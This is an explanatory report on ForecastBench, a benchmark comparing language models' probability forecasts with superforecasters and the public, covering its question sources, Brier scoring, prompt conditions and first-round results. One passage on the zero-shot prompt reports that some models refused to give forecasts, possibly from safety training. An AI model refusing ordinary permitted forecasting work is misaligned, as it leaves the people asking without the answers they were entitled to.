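# ForecastBench's prompting conditions for comparing language models with superforecasters

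## The questions, the score and the human forecasters in July 2024

ForecastBench is a benchmark of how accurately large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, predict real events. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs it, puts the same questions to models and to people, waits for the outcomes, and publishes the scores on a leaderboard. The people include superforecasters, who have a strong record of accuracy in forecasting tournaments. The paper *ForecastBench* (Karger, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) describes the design and the results of the first round, in July 2024.

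That round still supplies the human forecasts used in the comparison. When the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* appeared in July 2026, the institute had not collected superforecasters' predictions since 2024, though it planned a new round for the autumn. Every later claim about models catching up with human forecasters therefore depends partly on what those forecasters saw and did over ten days in July 2024.

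Earlier tests of forecasting by language models used past events whose outcomes had emerged after a model's knowledge cutoff, the date at which its training data ends. For example, a model whose data stopped in 2022 could be asked whether anyone would detonate a nuclear weapon in 2023. Karger and colleagues objected that such question sets become unusable as soon as newer models arrive with later cutoffs. The cutoffs are also estimates, and later stages of training can add facts from after the nominal date. Developers also have a financial interest in good scores. Using only questions with no known answer removes the risk of leaked answers, because no training data can contain an outcome that does not yet exist, but researchers must then wait for the outcomes, sometimes for years. The institute has kept to this rule. In October 2025, Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger ruled out both backdated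 forecasts and questions about events already resolved in *How well can large language models predict the future?*.

### Market and dataset questions

The questions all have yes-or-no answers and come from two kinds of source. Market questions come from Manifold, Metaculus, Polymarket and the RAND Forecasting Initiative, which are prediction markets and forecasting platforms where a crowd forecast already exists. One Metaculus question was whether a politician in a G20 country would claim before 2025 to have lost a major election because of a "deepfake", a fabricated image, video or recording. The institute preferred questions with plenty of trading or forecasting activity, because these tend to be better written, and used a language model to remove poor ones, such as "Will I finish my homework tonight?"

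Dataset questions come from templates that software fills in from regularly updated data series. The five sources were ACLED (a database of conflicts and protests), DBnomics and FRED (both economic data services), Wikipedia, and Yahoo! Finance. A typical question asked for the probability that the daily average temperature at the weather station in Abbeville, France, would be higher on a given future date than on the day forecasts were due.

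Each market question required one probability that the answer would be yes, while each dataset question required eight, one for each forecast horizon: 7, 30, 90 and 180 days, and one, three, five and ten years. In the first round, the forecast dates ran from 28 July 2024 to July 2034, so the three-, five- and ten-year forecasts still have no outcome.

Every night the institute's software updates a bank of several thousand such questions. For the first round it drew 1,000 of them as the model set, aiming for equal numbers from each source. Half were standard questions of the kind just described. The other half were combination questions, which paired two standard questions from the same source. For each pair, a model had to give the probability that both events would happen, that only the first would, that only the second would, and that neither would. The conference slides *ForecastBench*,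 by Karger, Bastani and colleagues (2025), list 250 questions of each type. Each model had to make one forecast for a standard market question, four for a market combination, eight for a standard dataset question and 32 for a dataset combination, which comes to 250 × (1 + 4 + 8 + 32), or 11,250 forecasts.

Combination questions test whether a forecaster notices that events are related. One example paired temperature questions for two French weather stations. If each station had a 50% chance of a warmer day and the two were independent, the chance of both being warmer would be 25%. But weather systems cover whole regions, so the true chance must be a good deal higher.

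The human set consisted of 200 standard questions drawn from the model set. It had no combination questions, because superforecasters' time is expensive. To get human scores on combinations later, the researchers multiplied people's forecasts on the two components as if the events were independent. This puts people at a disadvantage on the pairs where the relation between the events matters. According to the slides, the human set had 100 market and 100 dataset questions, but *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), an outside analysis of the benchmark's published data, counted 90 market questions.

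### The Brier score

The institute scored each forecast with the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability and the outcome:

(f − o)²

Here f is the forecast, between 0 and 1, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A perfect forecast scores 0, a completely confident but wrong one scores 1, and a forecast of 50% scores 0.25 whatever happens.

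On 12 July 2024 the Metaculus crowd gave the deepfake question a probability of 29%. A forecaster might have agreed, or might have thought that was too high and said 10%.

| Forecast | Score if the answer is no | Score if the answer is yes |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.0100 | 0.8100 |
| 29% | 0.0841 | 0.5041 |
| 50% | 0.2500 | 0.2500 |

The page for Metaculus' *Will a politician claim they lost a major election* (2023) records the answer as no, so the 10% forecast scored about 0.074 better than the crowd's. If a politician had made the claim, the forecast would have scored about 0.306 worse than the crowd's, a difference four times as large.

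Because of this asymmetry, a forecaster gains nothing on average by moving a probability toward the more likely answer. A forecaster who believes the chance is 29% can expect a score of 0.29 × 0.5041 + 0.71 × 0.0841, or about 0.206, by reporting 29%, and a worse score of 0.29 × 0.81 + 0.71 × 0.01, or about 0.242, by reporting 10%. Whatever the forecaster believes, reporting any other probability worsens the expected score. Statisticians call a score with this property strictly proper.

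To get an overall score, the researchers averaged the Brier scores on dataset questions, averaged those on market questions separately, and took the midpoint of the two means. The equal weighting has a large effect, since dataset questions yield many more forecasts. In the comparison with people that Karger and colleagues presented in 2025, which covered horizons up to 180 days, there were 422 dataset forecasts to score and 76 market forecasts. One market forecast therefore counted about five and a half times as much as one dataset forecast, and a few surprising market outcomes could shift the overall figure noticeably. (The institute has since changed how it adjusts and displays scores.)

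Many market questions run for years. One in the first round asked whether the Cavendish banana would fall below half of world banana exports before 2035. The researchers scored forecasts on open market questions against the previous day's crowd forecast, and replaced that provisional score once the platform settled the question. For example, if the crowd forecast on the deepfake question had fallen to 10% by the autumn, a forecast of 29% would have scored (0.29 − 0.10)², or about 0.036, and a forecast of 10% would have scored zero.

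In the version of *ForecastBench* published at the machine-learning conference ICLR, Karger, Bastani and colleagues (2025) defended the method by arguing that crowd forecasts move toward the truth as the resolution date approaches. That is a fair argument for questions about to close, but for a question with ten years to run, the provisional score mostly measures agreement with the crowd, which is easy for anyone who knows the crowd's number. The method can also give unhelpful forecasts better (lower) scores. In the first published results, a reference entry that always answered 50% necessarily scored 0.25 on dataset questions but only 0.165 on market questions, because an open question with a crowd forecast of 20%, for example, gives it a score of 0.09. The provisional scores were slow to disappear. By August 2026, two years later, Dominus found 57 resolved market questions among those the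 superforecasters had answered.

### The timeline and the two crowd prices

The institute fixed the question set at midnight (UTC) at the start of 12 July 2024. Forecasts were due by the end of 21 July, because the researchers needed the ten days in between to build and run the human surveys. They released the models' set of 1,000 questions only on the due date, which left 24 hours to answer and made it impractical for a team to forecast by hand and pass the results off as a model's. The researchers ran 17 models themselves, under several different prompts.

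For each question they also recorded a freeze value on 12 July. On a market question this is the crowd forecast that day, such as the 29% for the deepfake question. On a dataset question it is the latest figure in the series, such as 17.95 °C for Abbeville. Forecasts were due on 21 July. The crowd had more than a week to react to news before then, so its forecast on the due date, called the due-date price, is usually better than the freeze value. Dominus compared the two on 3,175 market questions from many rounds and found Brier scores of 0.0843 for the freeze value and 0.0767 for the due-date price.

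When a model failed to answer a question, the researchers substituted the due-date price for market questions and 50% for dataset questions. They conceded that the market rule might look too generous, but said a stricter one would have given an edge to teams that simply copied prices from the websites. The leaderboard includes a reference entry, the imputed forecaster, made up entirely of these substitute values.

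People and models had only roughly the same information, though Karger and colleagues held that they faced the same information environment because both sets of forecasts were due on the same day. Someone who completed a survey early in the window could not account for later events in it, and a model without access to news had no information about July 2024 beyond its prompt.

### The public and the superforecasters

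The 500 members of the public were recruited through Facebook advertisements and Prolific, a website for finding paid research participants. They first took a short survey with some forecasting and comprehension tasks, and the researchers excluded people whose responses looked suspicious, for instance because they answered too fast. The main survey paid $10, took about an hour and contained 20 questions picked at random from the 200. Because some questions asked for forecasts at several time horizons, a participant with an even split of question types had to give around 90 probabilities, each with a box beside it for a written rationale. Every question received at least 40 responses, and the average was 49.

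"The public" here means people who take online surveys. Three quarters of them were under 35. About 31% lived in South Africa and 15% in the United States, and the rest were spread over more than 30 countries.

The 39 superforecasters worked under much better conditions. Each had nine days and was paid at least $1,000, with bonuses for accuracy. They could search for information, and the researchers collected the search terms and web pages that the superforecasters found useful. Each began alone with 20 random questions from the same 200. Roughly halfway through, the researchers opened a group stage in which the superforecasters could read one another's forecasts and reasoning, discuss each question, revise their forecasts and take on more questions, which many did. The 200 questions drew an average of eight forecasts each, about twice what the initial assignments would have produced, although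 some had as few as three.

The researchers took the median of each group's forecasts for every question and horizon, and scored the resulting series as a single forecaster. The "superforecaster" that finished first on the leaderboard in this round is thus a composite of 39 people. A median limits the effect of individual blunders, so it will usually beat a typical member of the group. A model that answers once doesn't have this advantage, though the advantage was sometimes small because some of the superforecasters' medians came from only three forecasts.

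Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions and so has a stake in the result, thinks the procedure understated their ability. In *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* (April 2026), the company objected that the superforecasters had too many questions and too little time, and that they did not work in teams, even though research on superforecasting has found that teams improve accuracy. It typically assigns at least 16 superforecasters to a question, twice the average in this comparison. The objection about workload has some force, because each dataset question required forecasts at eight horizons. But the company overstates the lack of teamwork. There were no standing teams, but the superforecasters could share their reasoning and change their minds during the group stage.

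Both groups also saw recent values for the quantities they were forecasting. The survey screen for the deepfake question displayed the line "Last recorded value: 29.0%", identified it as the community prediction, and gave the freeze date of 12 July and the address of the Metaculus page. Dataset questions also came with the latest figure. For example, a question about a chess player's rating listed her current rating of 2489. Dominus found a freeze value attached to every market question in the human set, and found superforecasters using it. One wrote, "I think the current market price of 36% is about right."

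The human medians on market questions therefore measure what people could add to a crowd forecast they had already seen. A model that had to answer without the freeze value had a harder task than either human group.

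## What each prompt gave the models and was meant to isolate

ForecastBench took most of its prompts and its method of finding news from an earlier project at the University of California, Berkeley, *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models* (Halawi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024). The researchers built a system that searches for news about a question, has language models reason about the question, and averages the resulting forecasts. Three of the four researchers later worked on ForecastBench.

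The researchers tested the system on 914 questions from five forecasting platforms, all opened after 1 June 2023. The outcomes were already known, so they simulated forecasting by limiting the search to articles published before a chosen date. They then ran ablations, removing parts of the system to see how much each contributed.

| Forecaster | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Crowd on the platforms | 0.149 |
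| Full system | 0.179 |
| System without fine-tuning | 0.186 |
| System without fine-tuning or news | 0.206 |
| Best single model, asked directly for a probability | 0.208 |

Fine-tuning here means extra training on examples of reasoning that had led to better forecasts than the crowd's. Removing it worsened the score by 0.007, and removing the news as well worsened it by another 0.020. Without either, GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, did barely better with the best reasoning prompts the researchers could find than with no written reasoning. In a separate test of 14 models without news, a simpler reasoning prompt improved the scores of seven, worsened those of six and left one unchanged.

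For the models of 2023, current information seemed to matter far more than written reasoning. But these tests used only market questions, so the results were a poor guide to dataset questions, which determine half of a ForecastBench score.

Karger and colleagues kept the news search and the best reasoning prompt but did not fine-tune the models. They gave the models three prompts, each with and without the crowd forecast, and added an ensemble as a seventh baseline.

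### Zero-shot

In the zero-shot condition, the model receives the question, some background and the rules for deciding the answer, and must reply with only a probability. The prompt opens with "You are an expert superforecaster, familiar with the work of Tetlock and others." (Philip Tetlock, the psychologist best known for research on superforecasters, co-wrote the ForecastBench paper.) It then requires a number between 0 and 1 "UNDER ALL CIRCUMSTANCES", with the base rate (how often such events usually happen) as a fallback. Halawi and colleagues had added this requirement because some models refused to forecast, possibly as a side effect of safety training.

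ForecastBench capped the reply at 50 tokens (words or pieces of words), which leaves room for some numbers but not for an argument. It also set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses its words, to 0 so that repeated runs would give much the same answer.

Karger and colleagues meant the zero-shot prompt to assess raw forecasting ability "without sensitivity to prompting strategies", but even a short prompt's wording affects scores. When Halawi and colleagues tried five zero-shot wordings on 200 questions, the average score across 14 models ranged from 0.246 for the best to 0.279 for the worst, a larger spread than the improvement they later got from adding news. ForecastBench uses the best of the five, so its zero-shot scores reflect some prompt engineering, including the line about being an expert.

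### Scratchpad

The scratchpad prompt sets out seven steps for the model to write through:

1. Rephrase and expand the question without losing any information.
2. Give a few reasons why the answer might be no, and rate the strength of each.
3. Do the same for yes.
4. Weigh up these considerations, thinking "like a superforecaster (e.g. Nate Silver)".
5. State an initial probability.
6. Consider whether that probability is too confident or not confident enough, and whether anything is missing.
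7. Give the final answer.

The reply limit rises to 1,300 tokens. Karger and colleagues first considered 3,000, but found that the longest replies were about 1,250 tokens. The temperature stays at 0.

Comparing the scratchpad condition with zero-shot should isolate the effect of written reasoning, since both give the same facts about the question. But the scratchpad prompt also omits the opening line about being an expert, mentions superforecasters only in its fourth step, and does not demand an answer under all circumstances. A weak model could score better by refusing to answer a market question, because the due-date price that replaced its missing forecast was usually better than its own guess. The leading models gave valid forecasts on every question, so this does not affect them.

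The prompt's wording was also chosen under different conditions. Halawi and colleagues wrote 15 reasoning prompts, tested them on 2023 models with news summaries included, and chose this one because it scored best on questions that had resolved before June 2023 (0.167, against 0.170 for the runner-up). ForecastBench used it with newer models and, in this condition, without news. Wording that suited GPT-4 when it had 15 articles to read may not be the best for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Anthropic's strongest model in the first round, when it has none.

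Karger and colleagues also edited the text slightly, dropping a phrase that asked the model to use its knowledge and "the information provided", and a reminder in the sixth step to think about base rates. Their published version gives a question's closing date but not the current date, which the original included. On a market question, a model might therefore have had to guess how much time was left.

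A good reason to leave imperfect prompts unchanged is that constant prompting separates improvements in the models from improvements in prompting technique, as Bastani and colleagues pointed out in 2025. They accepted that the results probably understate what models can do with more careful preparation.

### Scratchpad with news

The third prompt adds summaries of news articles to the scratchpad prompt. They appear before the instructions, after the line "We have retrieved the following information for this question". The reply limit rises again, to 2,000 tokens.

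Finding the articles takes four steps:

- **Writing queries.** A November 2023 version of GPT-4 writes search queries from two different prompts. One asks for queries directly, while the other has the model break the question into sub-questions first. For an election, the direct approach tends to produce searches for polls, and the second adds topics such as campaign finance and the economy.
- **Searching.** The system sends the queries to two news services, NewsCatcher and Google News, with a limit of five words per query for the first and eight for the second. Halawi and colleagues had picked these two after comparing five services.
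- **Filtering.** GPT-3.5 Turbo, a cheaper and weaker OpenAI model, looks at the title and opening of each article and rates its relevance from 1 to 6. The system discards anything rated below 4.
- **Summarising.** GPT-3.5 Turbo condenses each remaining article, with instructions to use no more than 100 words and keep any details that bear on the question. Up to 20 summaries go into the prompt, sorted by date.

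For the news condition, the researchers left out models with a context window of 8,000 tokens or less, which could not take in much text at once. The average over all models in that condition therefore covers a different group from the averages in the other two, so it is only safe to compare conditions within the same model.

In principle, this is the cleanest of the contrasts. The scratchpad instructions do not change, so any difference between the two conditions should come from current information, apart from a possible small effect of the higher cap. But the comparison measures only the value of the articles this system found. To save money, the filter reads just the start of each article. Halawi and colleagues tested this shortcut on 169 articles, treating GPT-4's ratings of the full texts as correct. The filter kept 73% of the relevant articles, and 35% of the articles it kept were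 not relevant.

The system also searches only once, before the forecasting model sees the question, so the model cannot follow up on something it reads. Later evidence suggests that this matters. According to *AI forecasting in 2026*, an online review of research on AI forecasters, repeated searching guided by the model beats a single round of retrieval. The review also reports a correlation of 0.42 between the number of research services a forecasting bot used and its score in a tournament in autumn 2025. (Correlation is weak evidence here, because people who add more services probably put more work into the rest of the bot too.)

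The edited scratchpad no longer mentions "the information provided", so none of its seven steps directs the model to the news articles. For many dataset questions, the news may also contain little useful information. For example, news reports are unlikely to help much with predicting the temperature in Abbeville six months from now. If news failed to improve scores in this condition, that would not show that current information has no value for forecasting.

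### With and without the crowd forecast

The researchers ran each of the three prompts again with the freeze value and a short explanation of what it represented, which made six conditions. These conditions worked as follows for the deepfake question described earlier.

In the zero-shot condition, a model received the question, a background text written in May 2023, and the rule that the politician must have lost an election with more than three million votes cast. The background said that no major scandal had yet arisen from voters believing a deepfake. The model replied with a number. In the scratchpad condition, it received the same text but first wrote out reasons on each side, for instance that losing candidates have many other things to blame, or that fake recordings were becoming more convincing. With news, it could also use whatever the search had found about deepfakes and elections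 in the 14 months since the background was written.

The other three conditions repeated these but added the Metaculus community's forecast on 12 July, which was 29%. A zero-shot model could only repeat or adjust this figure, without explaining why. A scratchpad model could compare the crowd's forecast with its own list of reasons, and a scratchpad model with news could also look for developments the crowd might have missed.

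Judging by the scores, the freeze-value conditions probably did not apply to dataset questions, although Karger and colleagues described them as if they applied to both kinds of question, with the latest figure in the data series used in place of the crowd forecast. With the scratchpad, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 0.138 on dataset questions both with and without freeze values. Its zero-shot runs both scored 0.145, and GPT-4o's scratchpad runs both scored 0.161. Matches to three decimal places across hundreds of forecasts would be very unlikely if only one run in each pair had contained the current value.

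Other evidence supports the same reading. The conference slides for ForecastBench (2025) list crowd forecasts as an option for market questions only. The published template for pairs of dataset questions includes lines for the current values, and Bastani and colleagues wrote in 2025 that dataset questions include the current value and an explanation of it. So every model almost certainly saw the current value for every dataset question. "With freeze values" in the results means "with the crowd forecast", and dataset questions had three conditions rather than six.

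This makes the contrast easier to interpret, because it isolates the effect of seeing the crowd's forecast on market questions. But the crowd forecast can also reflect recent news. If a candidate had blamed a deepfake on 10 July, the Metaculus forecast would have jumped, and a model given the 12 July forecast would have benefited from the news without reading it. The effects of news and the crowd forecast therefore overlap, so adding them would overstate what a model gains from having both. A good score with the crowd forecast also doesn't show that a model weighed it sensibly, since copying it works well, as some later models' results showed.

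### The ensemble

For the seventh baseline, the researchers combined forecasts from GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Each model answered every question with each of three prompts written by superforecasters from the Forecasting Research Institute, for a total of nine forecasts per question.

The longest of these prompts has 15 steps. The model starts from a base rate for similar events, adjusts it up and down for the specifics of the case, and considers unlikely ways that either outcome could happen. It then makes a second estimate as betting odds, partly by imagining how the odds would change if certain related statements were true, and decides between the two estimates. The shortest prompt has five steps and uses only the betting-odds approach. The third resembles the standard scratchpad, except that the model must ignore the news until it has an initial probability, then use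 the articles to revise it. All three prompts include retrieved news, but the ensemble did not have the crowd forecast.

Karger and colleagues combined the nine forecasts using the median, the geometric mean and a related method that works with odds, and listed each result as a separate entry. They had chosen the three models by testing candidates on the questions collected by Halawi and colleagues. That test was questionable because GPT-4o's training data extended past the period those questions covered, as Karger and colleagues noted. The choice was still reasonable because the three models were among the strongest available at the time.

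### What people and models had to work with

All the forecasters had the latest figure on dataset questions. The table shows how their situations differed otherwise.

| Forecaster | Crowd forecast on market questions | News | Reasoning | Forecasts combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 12 July value; free to look up newer ones | Own searches | Nine days, with group discussion | About 8 per question |
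| Public | 12 July value, with the page's address | Whatever they knew or looked up | About an hour for 20 questions | About 49 per question |
| Zero-shot | None | None | None written | 1 |
| Zero-shot with freeze values | 12 July value | None | None written | 1 |
| Scratchpad | None | None | Seven steps | 1 |
| Scratchpad with freeze values | 12 July value | None | Seven steps | 1 |
| Scratchpad with news | None | Article summaries | Seven steps | 1 |
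| Scratchpad with news and freeze values | 12 July value | Article summaries | Seven steps | 1 |
| Ensemble | None | Article summaries | 5 to 15 steps | 9 |

No model condition matches that of the superforecasters. The closest is the scratchpad with news and freeze values, but the differences are still large. Superforecasters could check on Metaculus whether the crowd forecast had changed since 12 July, while the model had only the older figure. They could also keep searching when the first results were unhelpful.

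The comparison may be unfair to the models because, in six of the seven baselines, a single answer from one model is compared with the median of a group (last column). A model that loses to the superforecaster median might still be more accurate than most individual superforecasters. Karger and colleagues justified the ensemble by the advantage of combining forecasts, citing a Metaculus analysis in which the combined forecast of everyone on the platform beat combinations of its 5 to 30 best forecasters.

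Comparing a panel of superforecasters with one query to a chatbot is useful to someone choosing between the two. It is less useful for judging whether a model reasons about the future as well as an expert does, which would require scores for individual superforecasters on the same questions.

The ensemble only partly addresses the objection. It combines about as many forecasts as the typical superforecaster median, but they come from three models that were given the same article summaries and probably trained on much of the same text. Their errors are likely to be more alike than those of eight people who each did some research alone before discussing what they found. In the earlier Berkeley system, combining six forecasts from versions of GPT-4 improved the Brier score only from 0.1676 to 0.1649. The ensemble also lacked the crowd forecast, and no condition in the first round gave a group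 of models both the news and that forecast.

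## How scores differed by prompt in the first round

On the 200 questions that people also answered, the superforecasters' median forecasts scored 0.096, and those of the public, who took a one-hour paid survey, scored 0.121. The best model run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet with the scratchpad and freeze values (the crowd forecast), scored 0.122, about the same as the public. The best run without freeze values was also Claude 3.5 Sonnet with the scratchpad, at 0.136. Karger and colleagues based these scores on forecast horizons of up to 180 days. Much stronger models have since replaced all those in this round.

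The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.076 to 0.116 for the superforecasters and from 0.099 to 0.146 for Claude's best run. Although these intervals overlap, Karger and colleagues calculated that a difference this large would arise less than once in a thousand times if the two were equally accurate (p < 0.001). Their test is this sensitive because it is paired, meaning that it compares two forecasters on the same questions. A surprising outcome worsens every forecaster's score, which widens each interval but mostly cancels out in a paired comparison. The researchers used a bootstrap, repeatedly drawing random samples from the questions, with repeats allowed, and recalculating the difference in overall score each time.

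The test assumes that the questions are independent, which is doubtful. A fall in share prices would decide many of the Yahoo! Finance questions at once, and the 422 dataset forecasts came from only about 100 questions, each at several horizons. Karger and colleagues accepted that they might be overstating their confidence, but thought the variety of topics made this unlikely to change the conclusions. They are probably right about the gap between superforecasters and models, especially since Claude's run was the best of dozens and so probably had some luck, but differences of 0.005 between two prompts are much less reliable.

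### The same models under six conditions

The full set of 1,000 questions is better for comparing prompts because it yields 6,389 scored forecasts per run instead of 498. The table shows overall Brier scores for five leading models.

| Model | Zero-shot | Scratchpad | Scratchpad with news | Zero-shot, freeze values | Scratchpad, freeze values | News, freeze values |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.163 | 0.144 | 0.154 | 0.143 | 0.123 | 0.143 |
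| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.160 | 0.143 | 0.163 | 0.144 | 0.126 | 0.151 |
| GPT-4o | – | 0.150 | 0.152 | 0.170 | 0.128 | 0.137 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.157 | 0.145 | 0.147 | 0.150 | 0.134 | 0.139 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.161 | 0.171 | – | 0.139 | 0.156 | – |

A dash means that the run missed the published top 50, which ends at 0.171.

The prompting condition affected scores more than the choice among the top models did. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores varied by 0.040 across conditions, while four of the five models scored within 0.007 of one another with the plain scratchpad. A ranking that mixed conditions could therefore put almost any of these models first.

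Separate scores for the two kinds of question show where the differences came from. These are for the conditions without the crowd forecast:

| Model | Dataset: zero-shot | Dataset: scratchpad | Dataset: news | Market: zero-shot | Market: scratchpad | Market: news |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.192 | 0.169 | 0.184 | 0.134 | 0.120 | 0.124 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.204 | 0.172 | 0.211 | 0.117 | 0.115 | 0.114 |
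| GPT-4o | 0.223 | 0.186 | 0.190 | – | 0.114 | 0.114 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.217 | 0.162 | 0.166 | 0.097 | 0.128 | 0.129 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.186 | 0.201 | – | 0.136 | 0.141 | – |

(GPT-4o's zero-shot dataset score comes from its run with freeze values, which made no difference on dataset questions.)

### Written reasoning and combination questions

The scratchpad improved the overall scores of four of the five models. Claude 3 Opus did worse with it on both kinds of question. The other four improved mostly on dataset questions. On market questions, GPT-4 Turbo's score barely changed, and Gemini 1.5 Pro's got much worse, going from 0.097 to 0.128.

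The results on the human set, which had no combination questions, were also less favourable to the scratchpad prompt. GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.128 there with the zero-shot prompt and freeze values. Its scratchpad run with freeze values missed the top ten, so it scored 0.137 or worse. The older GPT-4 scored 0.132 zero-shot, and its scratchpad run with freeze values also missed the top ten. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did improve with the scratchpad, but by only 0.007 on dataset questions, compared with 0.023 on the full set. Much of the scratchpad's apparent benefit therefore probably came from combination questions.

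The models did poorly on combination questions. When Karger and colleagues added them to the human set, the superforecasters scored 0.076, the public 0.096 and the best model run, GPT-4o with the scratchpad and freeze values, 0.130. The gap between superforecasters and the best model roughly doubled, from 0.026 to 0.054.

Calculated from the published averages, the scores on the dataset combinations alone were about 0.179 for GPT-4o, 0.159 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 0.082 for the superforecasters. A forecaster who knew nothing and gave each of the four possible outcomes 25% would score 0.1875, the average of 0.75² for the outcome that happened and 0.25² for each of the three that did not. GPT-4o, with written reasoning, did only slightly better.

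The models most likely mishandled the probabilities of combined events. On single dataset questions, the superforecasters' lead over Claude was only 0.020, so the models would probably have done much better by multiplying their own forecasts for the separate events. Overlooking the connections between events can't explain the gap, because the researchers treated the events as independent in the human forecasts too, and those forecasts still scored far better.

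### The crowd forecast

Freeze values gave the most consistent gain. In all 13 comparisons in the first table between runs with and without them, the run with them scored better, by 0.007 to 0.022. The entire gain came from market questions, where it was about twice as large.

Some of the advantage may come from the provisional scoring of open market questions, which rewards agreement with the crowd. Suppose a question like the deepfake one was still open, and the crowd had moved from 29% to 25%. A model that copied the 29% would score 0.0016, while one that independently forecast 10% would score 0.0225, about 14 times as much. If the event then did not happen, the independent model would end up with the better score.

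The advantage from seeing the crowd forecast did not shrink as questions closed, though it should have if provisional scoring were the main cause. In an earlier version of Karger and colleagues' paper, which covered horizons only up to 90 days, GPT-4o's scratchpad runs had market scores of 0.094 without the crowd forecast and 0.054 with it. In the later version, the scores were 0.114 and 0.069. Both were worse, but the gap widened slightly, from 0.040 to 0.045. GPT-4 Turbo's gap also grew a little, and Gemini's stayed the same. Many questions were still open in the later version, so provisional scoring may still have caused some bias. The simpler explanation for the advantage is that the crowd was more accurate than the models.

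The imputed forecaster, which used only the crowd forecast by repeating the market price on the due date, scored 0.073 on the human set's market questions. The superforecasters scored 0.074, the public 0.089, and the best model run in the top ten 0.095. Nine days of research and discussion gave the superforecasters no measurable advantage over copying the due-date price. This does not show that they had nothing to add, because there were only 76 market forecasts to score and the provisional scoring favours a copied price over an original judgement.

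The models had only the older price, from 12 July. It was probably a little less accurate, but that is unlikely to explain a gap as wide as the one between 0.073 and 0.095. Even the better models probably made their forecasts worse by adjusting the price in their prompts.

Copying the crowd forecast was less useful overall, because the imputed forecaster gives 50% on every dataset question. The imputed forecaster still finished 17th on the full set, with a score of 0.149, ahead of every zero-shot run without the crowd forecast.

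### Why news did not help

Adding news to the scratchpad worsened the overall score in all eight comparisons on the full set, by 0.002 to 0.025. On the human set, GPT-4o did slightly better with news and freeze values (0.133) than with freeze values alone (0.137), but a difference that small could easily be chance. Karger and colleagues reported that news did not improve performance, but they did not test why.

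One possible explanation is that news has little bearing on dataset questions, such as the temperature in Abbeville. This would explain why scores didn't improve, but not why GPT-4 Turbo's dataset score worsened from 0.172 to 0.211. It also doesn't explain why the scores of all four models hardly changed on market questions, where news should have been more useful.

Another possibility is that the models ignored the articles, since none of the scratchpad's steps mentioned them. That also fits poorly. When models had the crowd forecast, adding news worsened the market scores of all four, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet going from 0.078 to 0.101. The articles evidently did change the forecasts, and they drew the models away from a number they would have done better to keep. (The provisional scoring exaggerates the damage, because it penalises any departure from the crowd.)

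The models might also have known enough without the news. If so, news should have helped the models with the oldest training data most. *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues, 2025) gives October 2023 as the end of GPT-4o's training data, nine months before this round. Yet GPT-4o scored 0.114 on market questions with or without news.

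Two explanations are plausible, though the first-round data do not directly support either. The first is that irrelevant articles distracted the models. The search system's filter did not always catch such articles in Halawi and colleagues' test. *Automated Oracle*, a survey of forecasting systems by accelxr, describes an experiment by Wang and colleagues (2024) in which unfiltered news produced worse forecasts than no news at all. Distraction would explain the deterioration on dataset questions in particular.

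The second possible reason is how long the questions ran. The same search system had improved scores in Halawi and colleagues' tests, but their questions had all closed by January 2024, within about eight months of opening. Many of ForecastBench's market questions had years to run, and recent news is of little use for predicting, for example, banana exports in 2034. Comparing the effect of news on short-term and long-term questions would test this explanation. The result applies only to one search system and the models of 2024, and later systems did benefit from better search.

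### Prompts written by superforecasters, and the ensemble

The three prompts that superforecasters wrote for the ensemble were no better than the standard scratchpad with news. Each was also run on single models, so the standard prompt can be compared with whichever of the three scored best on each model. Choosing the best of three after the fact favors the superforecasters' prompts, but three models still did worse with them. Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 0.159 against 0.147 with the standard prompt, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 0.159 against 0.154, and GPT-4o 0.168 against 0.152. GPT-4 Turbo scored about the same with both, at 0.162 and 0.163.

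The ensemble's three entries scored between 0.155 and 0.157. The best of them scored 0.242 on dataset questions, hardly better than always answering 50%. But it scored 0.068 on market questions without being given the crowd forecast, which is better than any individual run in the top 50, including those that were given it.

Missing answers would explain both of the ensemble's scores. The imputed forecaster, which consists entirely of the researchers' substitutes for missing answers, scored 0.250 and 0.048. The ensemble's three models averaged about 0.196 and 0.128 individually with the best of the superforecasters' prompts. A mixture of four-fifths substitutes and one-fifth real answers of that quality would score about 0.239 and 0.064, close to the ensemble's actual results.

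Four-fifths is also the share of all forecasts that were on combination questions, so perhaps the ensemble had no valid answers for those. Karger and colleagues do not mention such a failure, and this is only an inference from the scores, but it is strong enough that the ensemble's result should not count as evidence about combining models.

The researchers ran a smaller but more informative test on Halawi and colleagues' questions while designing the ensemble. The best ways of combining the three models scored 0.194, which was better than GPT-4o (0.207) and Gemini 1.5 Pro (0.214) but worse than Claude 3.5 Sonnet (0.178), although the margins of error were about 0.025. Averaging Claude's forecasts with those of two weaker models may have made them less accurate.

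### Later experiments on prompt wording

The first round compared one reasoning prompt with one zero-shot prompt. Schoenegger and colleagues compared 37 prompt variations with a control prompt that just asked for a percentage in a set format. Most of the variations added an instruction, such as to reason step by step or to start from a base rate. The researchers used 100 ForecastBench questions from December 2024 and four models: GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 405B, Claude 3.5 Haiku and a newer version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

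| Added instruction | Change in Brier score |
|---|---|
| Think in terms of frequencies | −0.014 |
| Start from a base rate | −0.011 |
| Reason step by step | −0.011 |
| List pros and cons | −0.009 |
| Act as a superforecaster | −0.001 |
| Use Bayesian reasoning | +0.030 |
| Propose, evaluate and select an answer | +0.033 |

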